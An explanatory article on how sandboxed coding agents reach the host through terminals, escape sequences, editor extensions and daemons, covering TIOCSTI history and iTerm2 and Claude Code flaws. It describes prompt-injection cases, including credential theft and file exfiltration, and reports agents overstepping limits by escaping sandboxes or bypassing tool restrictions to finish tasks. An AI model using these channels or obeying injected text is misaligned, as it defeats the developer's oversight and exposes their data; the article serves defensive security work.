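# Terminals, editor extensions and clipboards as escape channels for coding agents

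## How a sandboxed coding agent stays connected to the developer's computer

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits code and runs commands to carry out a software task. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google and the code editor Cursor. Many coding agents run their commands in a sandbox, which is any mechanism that limits what the agent's processes can read, write, run or contact. The host is the computer and user account outside the sandbox, which hold the developer's editor, keys and files.

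A sandboxed coding agent needs some connections to the developer's computer to be useful. It has to show its work in a terminal and change files that the developer has open in an editor, and it often needs a database or build service on the same machine. Any of these connections can become an escape channel, letting something inside the sandbox cause an action or reach data outside it.

### The agent's loop

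The program around the language model can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) documents how the parts fit together using Ark, a minimal open-source agent built for the purpose, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. On each pass, the agent sends the model a context made up of three parts: the system prompt (standing instructions from the agent's maker), the task, and a record of the tools run so far with their output. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as reading a file or running the tests. If the model requests a tool, the agent runs it on the local machine, adds the output to the record and repeats the loop. The agent has to send the record every time because the model retains nothing between calls.

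The model has access to the computer only through an ordinary program, which the operating system can restrict. But tool output enters the same context as the developer's instructions, and the model cannot reliably keep the two apart.

Ark has only five tools. Commercial agents usually add one that runs shell commands, often with a list of commands that need no approval. These lists restrict the agent less than they seem to. Alderson points out in *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* that an agent allowed to run a project's tests can run any code, because it can write the tests. This is a good part of the case for a sandbox, which restricts the process regardless of which command is used.

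Which part of the agent runs inside the sandbox also matters. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, describes Claude Code as having a privileged process outside the sandbox that decides for each command whether to enforce it. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, at first ran its whole loop inside a virtual machine. Anthropic later moved the loop out and left only code execution inside, because the entire product stopped working when the virtual machine failed to start. So when an agent is described as running in a sandbox, often only its commands run there.

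### Processes, accounts, terminals and sockets

A process is a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own memory, and the process must go through the kernel for nearly everything else, including opening a file, starting another program, and contacting a server. Each process runs under a user account. When it tries to open a file, the kernel checks that account against the file's owner and permissions.

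This scheme dates from when many people shared a computer, and it kept them out of one another's files. It does little to separate programs run by the same person. On a traditional Linux desktop, the developer's editor, browser and games can all read the developer's SSH keys, the files the developer uses to log in to servers.

Programs run by the same user usually act on each other's files and messages without checking where these came from. For a long time, checking would have added little security, because a hostile program under the same account could have read the same files directly or changed the other program's settings. That reasoning fails for a sandboxed process, which often still runs under the developer's account but lacks some of the developer's permissions. The programs around it generally check only the account.

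A pseudoterminal, or pty, is the kernel object that connects a program to a terminal window, carrying keystrokes to the program and text back to the window. The terminal window holds one end. The shell, which is the program that reads typed commands, holds the other, and so does every program started from that shell unless something gives it a terminal of its own. The stream of text sent to the window can also contain escape sequences, which are runs of characters that the terminal treats as commands instead of displaying, for instance to change a colour or move the cursor.

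A Unix socket is a connection point, usually shown as a file, through which processes on the same computer communicate. A background service, or daemon, creates the socket and waits for requests. File permissions control which accounts may connect, and the daemon can get the caller's account from the kernel, but neither check normally shows whether the caller is sandboxed. Some services listen on a local network port instead, where there is no account check unless the service requires a password or token.

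### Kinds of sandbox

The lightest sandboxes are rules that the operating system applies to an ordinary process and any processes it starts. macOS uses Seatbelt, which takes a profile of the operations that the process may and may not perform. Linux divides the work among several tools. Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file system, hiding any folder left out of that view, and can also remove network access. Landlock lets a process permanently give up access to parts of the file system for itself and its descendants. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests that a process makes to the kernel. It can block a type of call but cannot read the file name inside one, so it is usually combined with another tool.

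Claude Code sandboxes commands with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. By Anthropic's account, sandboxed commands may read files and may write inside the workspace, the agent's usual project folder, but have no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% after the sandbox was introduced. The design depends heavily on the closed network, because a process that can read a secret is harmless only if it can't send it anywhere. Any forgotten connection to a program with network access weakens this protection.

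Containers go further by giving a program its own files, process list and network, but they share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can undo the separation. Google's gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second, kernel-like layer between the container and the real kernel. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs on the company's servers.

Cowork uses a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machine separate from the host. The user's chosen folder and a settings folder appear inside it, but credentials stay in the host's keychain.

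Containers isolate an agent more strongly than process rules do, and virtual machines more strongly still. With any of the three, a shared folder, a socket passed into the sandbox, or a terminal that displays the agent's output still connects the agent to the developer's computer. Someone choosing a sandbox has to weigh both the strength of its isolation and the connections that remain, but product descriptions tend to focus on isolation.

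### What the agent runs, what it writes, and what the host does next

In July 2026 the security company Pillar Security published a series called *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026). Over several months, its researchers had reproduced escapes and boundary bypasses in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's agent-based editor. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and did not need to break the sandbox itself.

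The boundary between a coding agent and the developer's computer can be divided into three layers. "Direct execution" covers what the agent's process can run, "workspace writes" covers the files it can create or change, and "host trust" covers what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. An agent confined to the project folder can still affect the rest of the computer, because modern editors read that folder automatically. Python extensions look for an interpreter to use, Git integrations scan the repository, and task runners load the tasks the project defines, all on the host with the developer's full rights. Most products concentrate on execution and confine the agent to the workspace, on the assumption that it then cannot affect anything else.

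Cohen and colleagues sort their seven findings into four patterns: sandbox profiles that permit everything except a list of known dangers, project settings that are executable code, approval rules that rely on a command's name, and privileged daemons that the agent can reach. Pillar has a commercial interest in these handoffs because it sells a product that monitors them. Still, Cursor and OpenAI both shipped fixes, which suggests the problems are real. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google downgraded the two Antigravity findings as hard to exploit and left them unpatched.

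The model is about files, but terminals and clipboards don't carry files. It still works well enough if "writes" covers everything a sandboxed process can emit, including characters sent to a terminal, text placed on a clipboard and requests sent to a socket. Pillar's own findings already require part of this broader definition, because a request to a daemon is not a file either. The host side of the model also needs to include the developer, who reads the agent's output and acts on it.

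### The confused deputy

The host program in this arrangement is what computer security calls a confused deputy, a privileged program that acts on behalf of a less privileged one without distinguishing its own authority from the requester's. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file, which the user had no right to change.

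An editor extension that starts a program from the project folder fits the description, as does a daemon that carries out a request from a sandboxed caller. In both cases, the kernel correctly enforces the sandbox's rules, but the forbidden action still happens in a different process that is permitted to perform it. The sandbox's maker can fix such a flaw by cutting off access to the deputy, or the deputy's maker can add a check on where requests come from, and each has some reason to regard the repair as the other's job.

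### Where a crossing starts

A channel is only an opening, and something has to go through it. There are three usual origins.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The Next Web lists a project's README file, a bug report, a dependency and a proposed code change as common places to hide such text. Training has made models much harder to fool this way. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates are good for one developer working for an afternoon, but less reassuring when an attacker can try many targets at almost no cost.

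A case in Cowork shows how an injection can succeed even when the sandbox works as designed. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other workspace files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic, and it did not check whose account was receiving the files. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy in the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token.

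Malicious instructions can also reach the agent through the developer. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt looked like routine set-up work but included a step that sent cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic classifies this as direct prompt injection, using the term more broadly than usual. It concedes that a defence based on the user's intent cannot detect the attack when the user supplies the instruction.

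An agent that installs a package or runs a stranger's test suite executes other people's code with whatever access its commands have. If that code is malicious, it can do harm however well the model resists trickery. Teams can reduce this risk by pinning a dependency's version and reviewing its source. But Anthropic notes that these habits miss prompt injection, so the same package may need checking both for malicious code and for text written to manipulate the model.

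The agent's persistence with a task is the newest of the three origins and the hardest to measure. The agent meets an obstacle, and the way around it happens to lead outside the sandbox, with no attacker involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

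How often this happens depends heavily on the model and on what is counted. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports on a separate test with a looser measure. Recent Claude models, given routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes with something useful just outside, reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. However, the newest models used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

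These scenarios were designed to tempt agents, so the rates don't measure how often agents escape in daily work. Faisal reports that removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by at most 6 points. Changing how the prompt described the job had a larger effect. The rate fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models without passages that put the model in charge of the whole machine, or that asked for a thorough search and a list of the places searched. Many developers write such instructions for good reasons.

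The cause of an attempted leak matters less at the sandbox boundary, because a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it. This holds whether the cause is an attacker's text, a hostile package or a model that goes beyond its task.

### Identifiers, scores and the list of channels

Publicly disclosed flaws usually receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2026-48124 for one of Pillar's findings in Cursor. Vendors, researchers and customers use the identifier to confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. It does not indicate how dangerous the flaw is, and a fix can be released before the identifier is published. Many projects also publish advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub, with identifiers that begin with GHSA.

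The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 or more counts as high, and 9.0 or more as critical. The score reflects how an attacker gets access, what privileges the attack requires, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage follows. User involvement is hard to judge for coding agents. If a developer asks an agent to look at a poisoned repository, one assessor may see a victim who had to make a mistake, while another may see someone using the product as intended. As a result, similar flaws can get quite different scores.

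The table lists the channels by where they lead. "Host" means a program outside the sandbox acts on what comes through. "Person" means the developer reads or uses what comes through and then acts.

| Channel | What passes through it | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal input | Characters that a shell outside the sandbox may take for typing | Host |
| Terminal output | Text for the developer, mixed with escape sequences for the terminal | Both |
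| Clipboard | Text that host programs can read and the developer may paste | Both |
| Editor bridge (a local server in an editor extension) | Requests to see the editor's contents or act on them | Host |
| Remote session | Messages from a remote or containerised project to the editor window on the host | Host |
| Local service | Requests to a daemon that runs outside the sandbox | Host |
| Project file | Code and settings that host programs load and the developer reviews or runs | Both |

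## Programs that put characters into the terminal's input

A developer usually starts a coding agent from a shell in a terminal window, so the agent shares that shell's pseudoterminal. Besides writing output to the window, a sandboxed program may be able to add characters to the terminal's input, and the shell outside the sandbox can later run them as a command.

### From the keyboard to the shell

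When the developer presses a key, the terminal program writes the matching character to its end of the pseudoterminal. The kernel passes the character through a layer called the line discipline. In its traditional mode, this layer collects a line of text, applies backspaces and releases the line when the developer presses Enter. It also turns a few keys into signals, which is how Ctrl-C interrupts a running program. All other characters wait in an input queue until a program reads them. Modern shells turn off the kernel's line editing and edit lines themselves, but they still read from that queue.

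The kernel groups processes into sessions, and each session can have one controlling terminal. Opening a terminal window normally creates a new session with the shell as its leader. Every program the shell starts, directly or indirectly, inherits the session. The shell keeps one group of the session's processes in the foreground, where they can read the keyboard. According to the manual of illumos, an operating system descended from Solaris, the kernel can stop a background group that tries to use the terminal. Shells rely on this mechanism, called job control, to suspend one program and resume another.

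A sandboxed program stays in the developer's terminal session unless the sandbox's maker arranges otherwise. Bubblewrap's limits on files and network, for example, don't take the program out of the session, and neither does sending its output to a file or to the agent. While it is in that session, the program shares an input queue with the shell outside the sandbox, and some kernels let it write to that queue as well as read from it.

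### TIOCSTI

A program can put characters into a terminal's input with TIOCSTI, an ioctl (a request to the kernel about a particular device). Each TIOCSTI request places one character in the terminal's input queue. For most of its history, Linux allowed the request if the terminal was the caller's own controlling terminal, or if the caller held CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative privilege. This rule stops users from inserting input into each other's terminals, but it allows a sandboxed program in the developer's session to do so, because the program shares the developer's controlling terminal.

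In *TIOCSTI is a kernel problem*, De Boyne Pollard (2023) traces TIOCSTI to the C shell and the BSD Mail program, which left line editing to the kernel. When the C shell completed a file name, it had to push the missing letters back into the kernel's input so that the user could keep editing the line. Mail did something similar with message headers. Later line editors keep the text in their own memory and don't need TIOCSTI. The only remaining use De Boyne Pollard lists is BRLTTY, a program for Braille devices, which uses TIOCSTI to deliver a blind user's typing to the Linux console.

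isopenbsdsecu.re's *TIOCSTI hardening* traces warnings about the danger back to a 1985 email from John Bruner to the Security Digest mailing list. In 1989 Ken Stauffer and Theo de Raadt wrote an exploit for SunOS, and in 1997 the hacker magazine Phrack described the same abuse on Linux. According to De Boyne Pollard, AT&T's System V never had the TIOCSTI request, and the BSD-based systems of the early 1990s restricted it. Linus Torvalds added it to Linux in December 1993, after several years of argument about it on Usenet.

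*selftests/tty* (Saxena, 2025), a set of tests for the Linux kernel, describes the inserted characters as appearing to come from the user. The terminal's input queue does not record which process or device supplied each character, so even a more careful shell could not check where they came from. While a sandboxed program runs in the foreground, the shell waits and reads nothing. When the program exits, the shell reads whatever is in the queue and runs it with the developer's full rights, which makes the shell a confused deputy.

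### The cases in bubblewrap and Flatpak

The best-known sandbox case is CVE-2017-5226 in bubblewrap. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2017-5226 Detail* (2017) describes a sandboxed program that uses TIOCSTI to escape to the parent session. Bubblewrap gained an option to start the program in a new session, but the tool that calls bubblewrap has to enable it. Böck's *TTY pushback vulnerabilities / TIOCSTI* (2023) still lists bubblewrap among the tools affected by default.

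Flatpak, a system for distributing sandboxed desktop applications on Linux, runs them through bubblewrap. From version 0.8.1, it used a seccomp filter to block TIOCSTI. According to Debian's *CVE-2019-10063*, on 64-bit computers the filter checked more of the request number than the kernel used. A program could change the part the kernel ignored, and the request would pass the filter and still work. Flatpak fixed this in versions 1.0.8, 1.2.4 and 1.3.1.

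Vulners, a vulnerability database, gives this incomplete fix a CVSS score of 10, based on a network attack that needs no user action. That overstates the danger for most people, because someone has to run a malicious application from a terminal and then return to the shell. A coding agent comes much closer to meeting these conditions because it routinely runs unfamiliar code from a terminal.

In March 2023 Jakub Wilk pointed out on the oss-security mailing list that blocking TIOCSTI was not enough. Another Linux request, TIOCLINUX, can copy and paste text on virtual consoles, the full-screen text terminals that Linux provides without a graphical desktop. A sandboxed program could use it to copy text from the screen and paste it back as input. Three days later, *TIOCLINUX can send commands outside sandbox if running on a virtual console* (McVittie, 2023) announced fixed versions of Flatpak,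 which extended the seccomp filter to TIOCLINUX. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-28100 (NVD, *CVE-2023-28100 Detail*).

Few developers who use coding agents are exposed to this flaw. McVittie notes that it does not affect ordinary terminal windows such as xterm, gnome-terminal and Konsole, and Böck adds that it does not work over SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote computer. It remains a concern for anyone who runs an agent on a machine's bare text console.

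The kernel's own fix for TIOCLINUX took longer to agree on. Böck proposed a switch to disable TIOCLINUX entirely. Wilk (2023) replied that it also has functions unrelated to copying and pasting, and that systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, appears to use some of them. Böck's final patch restricted only the functions for selecting and pasting text, which have required CAP_SYS_ADMIN since Linux 6.7.

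### Defences outside the kernel

The simplest defence is to start the sandboxed program in its own session, without a controlling terminal. The program may still be able to print to the developer's window, but the kernel will refuse its TIOCSTI requests unless the program has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The program also loses job control, so Ctrl-C no longer reaches it directly, the shell cannot suspend it in the usual way, and an interactive shell inside the sandbox works poorly. This matters little for a coding agent that runs compilers and tests, because the agent can stop those processes itself.

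A separate pseudoterminal preserves more of the normal behaviour. The program that launches the sandbox creates a second pseudoterminal, attaches the sandboxed program to it, and copies text between it and the developer's terminal. Any characters the sandboxed program inserts go into the second pseudoterminal's input queue, which the developer's shell never reads. This also protects the developer's terminal from other unwelcome requests, such as changes to its settings.

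The launcher has to do considerably more work, though. According to De Boyne Pollard, it must stay running, relay every character, pass on signals, handle suspension, and make sure that programs still see the right login name. A tool like su, which only needs to switch users, would become a small version of screen, a program that manages several terminals in one window. In March 2023, su and sudo both offered a separate pseudoterminal as an option. Böck considered this inadequate because users would have to know about the risk and turn the option on.

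A system-call filter keeps job control and needs no relay, but its author has to know about every dangerous request, which nobody did until Wilk's message, and identify each one exactly, which Flatpak's first filter did not do. Android instead listed the terminal requests that programs may make. isopenbsdsecu.re dates this list to June 2015, and Kralevich (2017), in *TIOCSTI not going away*, reports that Android 8.0 dropped TIOCSTI along with a number of other terminal requests. An allowlist can break legitimate programs, but maintainers hear about that from users, whereas a gap in a blocklist goes unnoticed until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

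### The dispute over whose problem it was

All of these defences rely on whoever writes the sandbox to implement them. In April 2017, Matt Brown proposed addressing the problem in the kernel, with an option, off by default, that would limit the TIOCSTI request to privileged programs (Brown, 2017, *make TIOCSTI ioctl require CAP_SYS_ADMIN*). The option copied a feature of grsecurity, a separately maintained set of security patches for Linux. Brown expected it to affect only a few programs, such as csh, tcsh and xemacs.

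Alan Cox, a long-standing kernel developer, repeatedly rejected the patch. Cox first objected that a program sharing someone's terminal can do much else to it, such as change its speed, its font or the meaning of its keys, and that a separate pseudoterminal deals with all of these problems at once. In May, Cox (2017) wrote that blocking TIOCSTI "fixes nothing and breaks apps". In Cox's view, sudo and the other mainstream tools already handled this correctly, so other programs could too.

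Micay (2017) answered that sudo handled this correctly only because someone had reported it as vulnerable. Su and sudo had received fixes in 2005. The same flaw was reported in chroot, runuser, pkexec and SELinux's sandbox tool in 2016, and in bubblewrap and Flatpak in 2017. Micay also asked whether the bubblewrap flaw left any other way to run code outside the sandbox once TIOCSTI was gone, and could find none. This question was central to the dispute because changing a font is a nuisance, while running a command in the developer's shell gives the attacker all of the developer's access.

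Kees Cook, who works on hardening the kernel, supported the patch. Cook (2017) argued that the kernel has a responsibility to protect programs from an interface they regularly misuse, and compared Cox's position to refusing seat belts because something might come through the windscreen. Another participant, lazytyped, objected that every new switch needs maintenance, that features which are off by default tend to be neglected, and that attackers may find another route. Cook replied that distributions had turned on an earlier kernel switch restricting symbolic links in shared folders, and that reports of the corresponding flaws had fallen from 2013 onwards, although he admitted that the data were noisy.

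The patch was not merged. Solar Designer (2017), the founder of the security project Openwall, reviewed Cox's examples on the oss-security list and found the other terminal tricks less severe or less general than TIOCSTI.

On 29 June 2017 Theo de Raadt, who had helped write the SunOS exploit 28 years earlier, changed TIOCSTI in OpenBSD so that it did nothing but return an error. The reason in the commit log was "risks known for decades". The change broke very little. Miller (2017) reports that only csh and mail had used the request in OpenBSD's base system, and both had already been rewritten. De Raadt named 11 add-on programs that might still use it, among them Emacs, QEMU and BRLTTY. Emacs called it in only one place, for a feature that apparently only an obsolete Lisp mode used. Zoulas (2017) wrote that tcsh would lose no functionality.

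Later events support both sides. The TIOCLINUX flaw was the kind of alternative route Cox had warned about, though it worked only on virtual consoles, an exception Cook had acknowledged. Cox's advice is still the best for someone writing a sandbox, because a separate pseudoterminal protects against requests nobody has thought of yet. It failed as a policy for the whole system because it depended on every author knowing about the problem, and for three decades many did not. Blame also shifted toward the kernel. In April 2023, a Debian maintainer named Chris reassigned an old bug report about su from the package that contains su to the kernel.

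### The Linux 6.2 switch and Braille keyboards

Cook tried again in October 2022 and met almost no resistance. *Allow TIOCSTI to be disabled* (Cook, 2022) added a build option and a setting that an administrator can change while the system is running. Both arrived in Linux 6.2 in February 2023. The kernel's developers have a firm rule against breaking existing programs, so TIOCSTI remained available by default and each distribution had to decide whether to disable it. In the discussion of the patch, Geert Uytterhoeven remarked that this default fitted badly with a help text that called TIOCSTI dangerous.

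That help text also claimed that TIOCSTI no longer had a meaningful use. Samuel Thibault objected in December 2022 that BRLTTY depended on it for typing on the Linux console. Thibault agreed that security-minded distributions ought to disable it, so he asked for an exception in advance. The request led to no change for six months. Debian then disabled TIOCSTI, and blind users who restarted their computers with Linux 6.3 found that their Braille keyboards no longer worked. Thibault's bug report to Debian (2023) describes the workaround, which was to turn TIOCSTI back on for the whole system and accept the old risk. People also discussed building the workaround into the BRLTTY package. Ubuntu installs that package by default, so this would have removed the protection for everyone there.

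Other developers suggested that BRLTTY use a pseudoterminal instead. Thibault replied that this would leave the login prompt inaccessible, because the pseudoterminal would exist only after login. De Boyne Pollard disagrees and says that a workable design without TIOCSTI had been available since 2014. Cook proposed the compromise that the kernel adopted, and Thibault (2023) wrote the patch in July. It lets a program with CAP_SYS_ADMIN use TIOCSTI even when the switch is off. Thibault had wanted a narrower privilege for this one purpose. BRLTTY's developers were trying to reduce the program's privileges, but the exception gives them a reason to keep CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is one of the broadest.

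Because of this exception, the kernel switch gives no protection when a developer runs an agent as root without a sandbox, or in a container that has full privileges on the host. The exception does not apply to an agent that is root only inside an ordinary bubblewrap sandbox, because the kernel checks for the privilege on the host itself.

### Current defaults and coding agents

Several distributions have moved to disable TIOCSTI, which the kernel allows by default. Debian's *Disable TIOCSTI for trixie* (2023) records the change in a May 2023 kernel package, in preparation for the trixie release. In December 2023, Berthing (2023) and Porte (2023) approved a patch that turns TIOCSTI off in Ubuntu's development kernel on all six supported processor types. Arch Linux had evidently disabled it by March 2023, when Dragon (2023) filed a request to restore it.

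A distribution's name is only a rough guide to whether TIOCSTI is allowed, since an administrator can reverse the default at any time. Anyone assessing a machine can read the current value of dev.tty.legacy_tiocsti, the setting named in the help text *Allow legacy TIOCSTI usage*. The host's setting also applies inside containers, because they share the host's kernel. A TIOCSTI request made inside a virtual machine cannot reach the input queue of the developer's shell.

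Bubblewrap has become a standard part of coding agents on Linux. Claude Code uses it, and Codex made it the default Linux sandbox in version 0.115.0, according to viyatb-oai in *fix(sandboxing): reject WSL1 bubblewrap sandboxing*. The Codex code change *feat(linux-sandbox): vendor bubblewrap and wire it with FFI* divides the sandboxing between bubblewrap and a seccomp filter. Neither protects the terminal automatically, because bubblewrap leaves a command in the developer's session unless the agent requests a new session, and a seccomp filter blocks TIOCSTI only if its author included a rule for it.

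A developer can check how a given version of an agent behaves by looking up a command in Linux's process list while the agent is running it. The list can show the session and controlling terminal of every process. If the sandboxed command is in the same session as the developer's shell, the two share an input queue, and only a filter or the kernel switch keeps the command from inserting characters into it. An agent can avoid relying on either by starting each command in a new session, with a separate pseudoterminal if the command needs one. This also protects developers whose distributions have left TIOCSTI enabled.

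## Terminal output that the terminal or the reader takes for something else

Starting a sandboxed command in its own session, with a separate pseudoterminal, keeps it from inserting characters into the developer's shell. But the developer still wants to see the command's output, which can contain escape sequences. Some of these make the terminal send a reply as if the developer had typed it, and a shell may read and run that reply. Others only change what the developer sees.

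### One stream for text and commands

A terminal receives text and escape sequences through a single channel and has to separate them by looking for special characters. Most sequences start with the escape character, which the Esc key also sends. *Terminal Lucidity* (2025), a study of the terminal and its possible future, traces these sequences to the VT series of video terminals from Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A standard later covered some of them. Xterm, the traditional terminal program on Unix desktops, supports standard sequences, DEC's sequences and some of its own.

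Sending text and control sequences over the same channel causes trouble even without an attacker. Bytes in a binary file may happen to form escape sequences, so displaying the file by mistake can scramble the terminal window. Input is similarly ambiguous, so many programs pause briefly after receiving an escape character to distinguish a press of the Esc key from the start of a longer sequence.

Most escape sequences have ordinary uses. Compilers use them to colour error messages, and package managers use them to move the cursor back and redraw a progress bar. A coding agent uses the same sequences to keep its input box at the bottom of the window. Other sequences set the window's title, turn a file name into a clickable link or, in some terminals, write to the clipboard. A program can also query the terminal for details such as the cursor's position, the background colour or the supported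 features. The terminal has no separate way to reply, so it sends the answer as input, as if the user had typed it.

Normally the program that sent the query reads the terminal's answer. If the query came from a text file that the developer displayed, the shell reads the answer instead. Usually this leaves a few odd characters on the command line, which the developer deletes. It becomes an escape channel when the file's author can choose what the answer contains.

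The defences against TIOCSTI do little here. The terminal program writes its answer to a query at its own end of the pseudoterminal, as it does with a key press, so neither a system-call filter nor the kernel switch blocks it. A launcher that relays output from a second pseudoterminal will usually relay the query too.

### Answers that the shell could run

The oldest well-known example is title reporting. A program could set a window's title to any text and then have the terminal send that text back as if the user had typed it. Security researchers publicised this in 2003, and most terminal makers have since turned title reporting off by default.

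CVE-2008-2383 was a similar flaw in xterm. When xterm answered a query about its settings, it could repeat part of the query. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2008-2383* (2009) relates the flaw to two others from 2003 and notes that the repeated text could include line breaks. A shell treats a line break as the Enter key, so a command in the answer could run without the developer doing anything more than displaying a file.

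Weimer (2009), in *New xterm packages fix remote code execution*, credited Paul Szabo with discovering the flaw and announced Debian's fix on 2 January 2009. As a precaution, Debian also stopped escape sequences from changing the font, redefining keys or altering certain window properties. Users reported that they needed to change fonts, so four days later Weimer (2009), in *Debian Security Advisory DSA-1694-2*, announced a second update with a setting for changing fonts.

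In 2022 the same mistake was found in several newer terminals, including iTerm2 and mintty. Their developers had followed xterm's documentation, which called for the terminal to repeat an invalid query, although DEC's manuals did not. The 2009 fix to xterm had not corrected its documentation.

### iTerm2's integration features

iTerm2, a popular terminal program for macOS, has had this kind of trouble several times, partly because it offers more than most terminals. Some of its features depend on messages that other programs send in their output. One of them works with tmux, a program that manages several terminal sessions. In October 2019, CERT Coordination Center's *iTerm2 with tmux integration is vulnerable to remote command execution* (2019) warned that malicious output could use this feature to run commands in versions up to 3.3.5. Mozilla's *Critical Security Issue identified in iTerm2*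 reports that an audit it had funded found the flaw, and that version 3.3.6 fixed it.

iTerm2 versions 3.5.0 and 3.5.1 then brought title reporting back by accident, because they ignored the setting that disables it (Leadbeater 2024, *iTerm2 3.5.x title reporting bug*). An attacker could combine this bug with iTerm2's tmux integration, which is on by default, to inject code into the terminal (OSV, *CVE-2024-38396*, severity score 9.8). Version 3.5.2 fixed the problem.

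CVE-2026-41253 involves a different feature, for remote sessions. When a developer connects to another computer over SSH, iTerm2 can start a small helper script there to identify the shell, upload files and run commands. Nguyen (2026), in *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2*, explains that the helper sends its messages to iTerm2 as escape sequences in ordinary terminal output, rather than over a separate connection.

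iTerm2 accepted such messages without checking that a real helper had sent them. A text file could therefore imitate the helper's side of the exchange. iTerm2 would respond with commands intended for the remote computer, but with no remote helper present, the developer's own shell received them. iTerm2 was the confused deputy here, and displaying a file was enough to set it to work.

Most of what reached the shell was encoded text that matched no command and did nothing. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41253* (2026), an attack could succeed only if the folder where the developer displayed the text also contained a malicious file with a suitable name. This rules out most attacks through a stray download or a message from a server, but developers often work in other people's repositories, which may already contain such a file.

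MITRE, which assigned the flaw's identifier, gave it a severity score of 6.9 (medium), rating the attack as complex but needing no action from the user. The US National Vulnerability Database later gave the flaw 7.8 (high), rating the attack as simple but dependent on the user doing something. Both readings are defensible, since the attack needs an unusual arrangement of files and someone to display one of them. GCVE also lists a statistical forecast from October 2026 that put the chance of exploitation at about 0.2%.

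Nguyen, of the security company Calif, used OpenAI's Codex to find the flaw. Calif reported it to iTerm2 on 30 March 2026, and a fix appeared in the public source code the next day. Calif published its account on 17 April, before any stable release contained the fix. VPN Central's *iTerm2 flaw turns terminal text into code execution* reports that version 3.6.10, the first stable release with the fix, came out on 20 April. Anyone using 3.6.9 or earlier is still exposed.

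A commenter on Calif's blog objected that two weeks was too short and that early publication left users with no practical way to protect themselves. Calif replied that the patch had described the abuse as "hypothetical", that the post was meant to show otherwise, and that iTerm2's author agreed to release a fix after the post appeared. The objection is fair, but waiting would not have kept the flaw fully secret, because Calif had also rebuilt a working attack from the patch alone. From 31 March, anyone who read iTerm2's source code closely could have learned of the flaw.

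### Output that misleads the developer

The second effect is that a terminal can process every escape sequence correctly and still show the developer something different from the text the program sent. This matters more with a coding agent than with an ordinary program, because the model acts on the text while the developer supervises it by watching the screen.

In 2024, Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* gave an early demonstration, building on Leon Derczynski's finding that language models can produce the escape character in their answers. Its small test program asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise a file or web page and printed the answer unfiltered. Hidden instructions in the material led the model to add escape sequences to its summary that changed the colours, moved the cursor and cleared the screen. In other tests the model produced invisible text, and links that would send data from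 the conversation to an outside server if the user clicked them. VS Code's terminal asked for confirmation before opening such a link.

Embrace The Red also reproduced a leak that needed no click. Apple's Terminal looked up a domain name when it displayed certain sequences, and the name could carry data from the conversation. A sandboxed agent can leak data this way even if its network is closed, because the terminal program runs on the host.

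These were tests against a purpose-built program, and some took several attempts. In April 2025, *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reported the problem in a real product, Claude Code version 0.2.76. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools. A server supplies each tool's description and later its results. Trail of Bits found that Claude Code did not filter escape sequences from the descriptions or the results.

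A malicious server could therefore show the developer one thing and the model another. In the main test, part of a tool's result was in the same colour as the window's background. The developer saw an ordinary description of some computers, while the model also read an instruction about where to get software packages and later recommended the attacker's server. Trail of Bits describes other ways to hide an instruction, such as moving the cursor back to print harmless text over it, or clearing the screen after it. A link can also display one address and lead to another.

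The colour method fails if the developer's background isn't the colour the attacker expected, but overwriting and clearing work with any colours. In each case the instruction is an ordinary prompt injection, and the model may well refuse it. The escape sequences remove a second safeguard by hiding the instruction from the developer, who might otherwise have noticed it on the screen.

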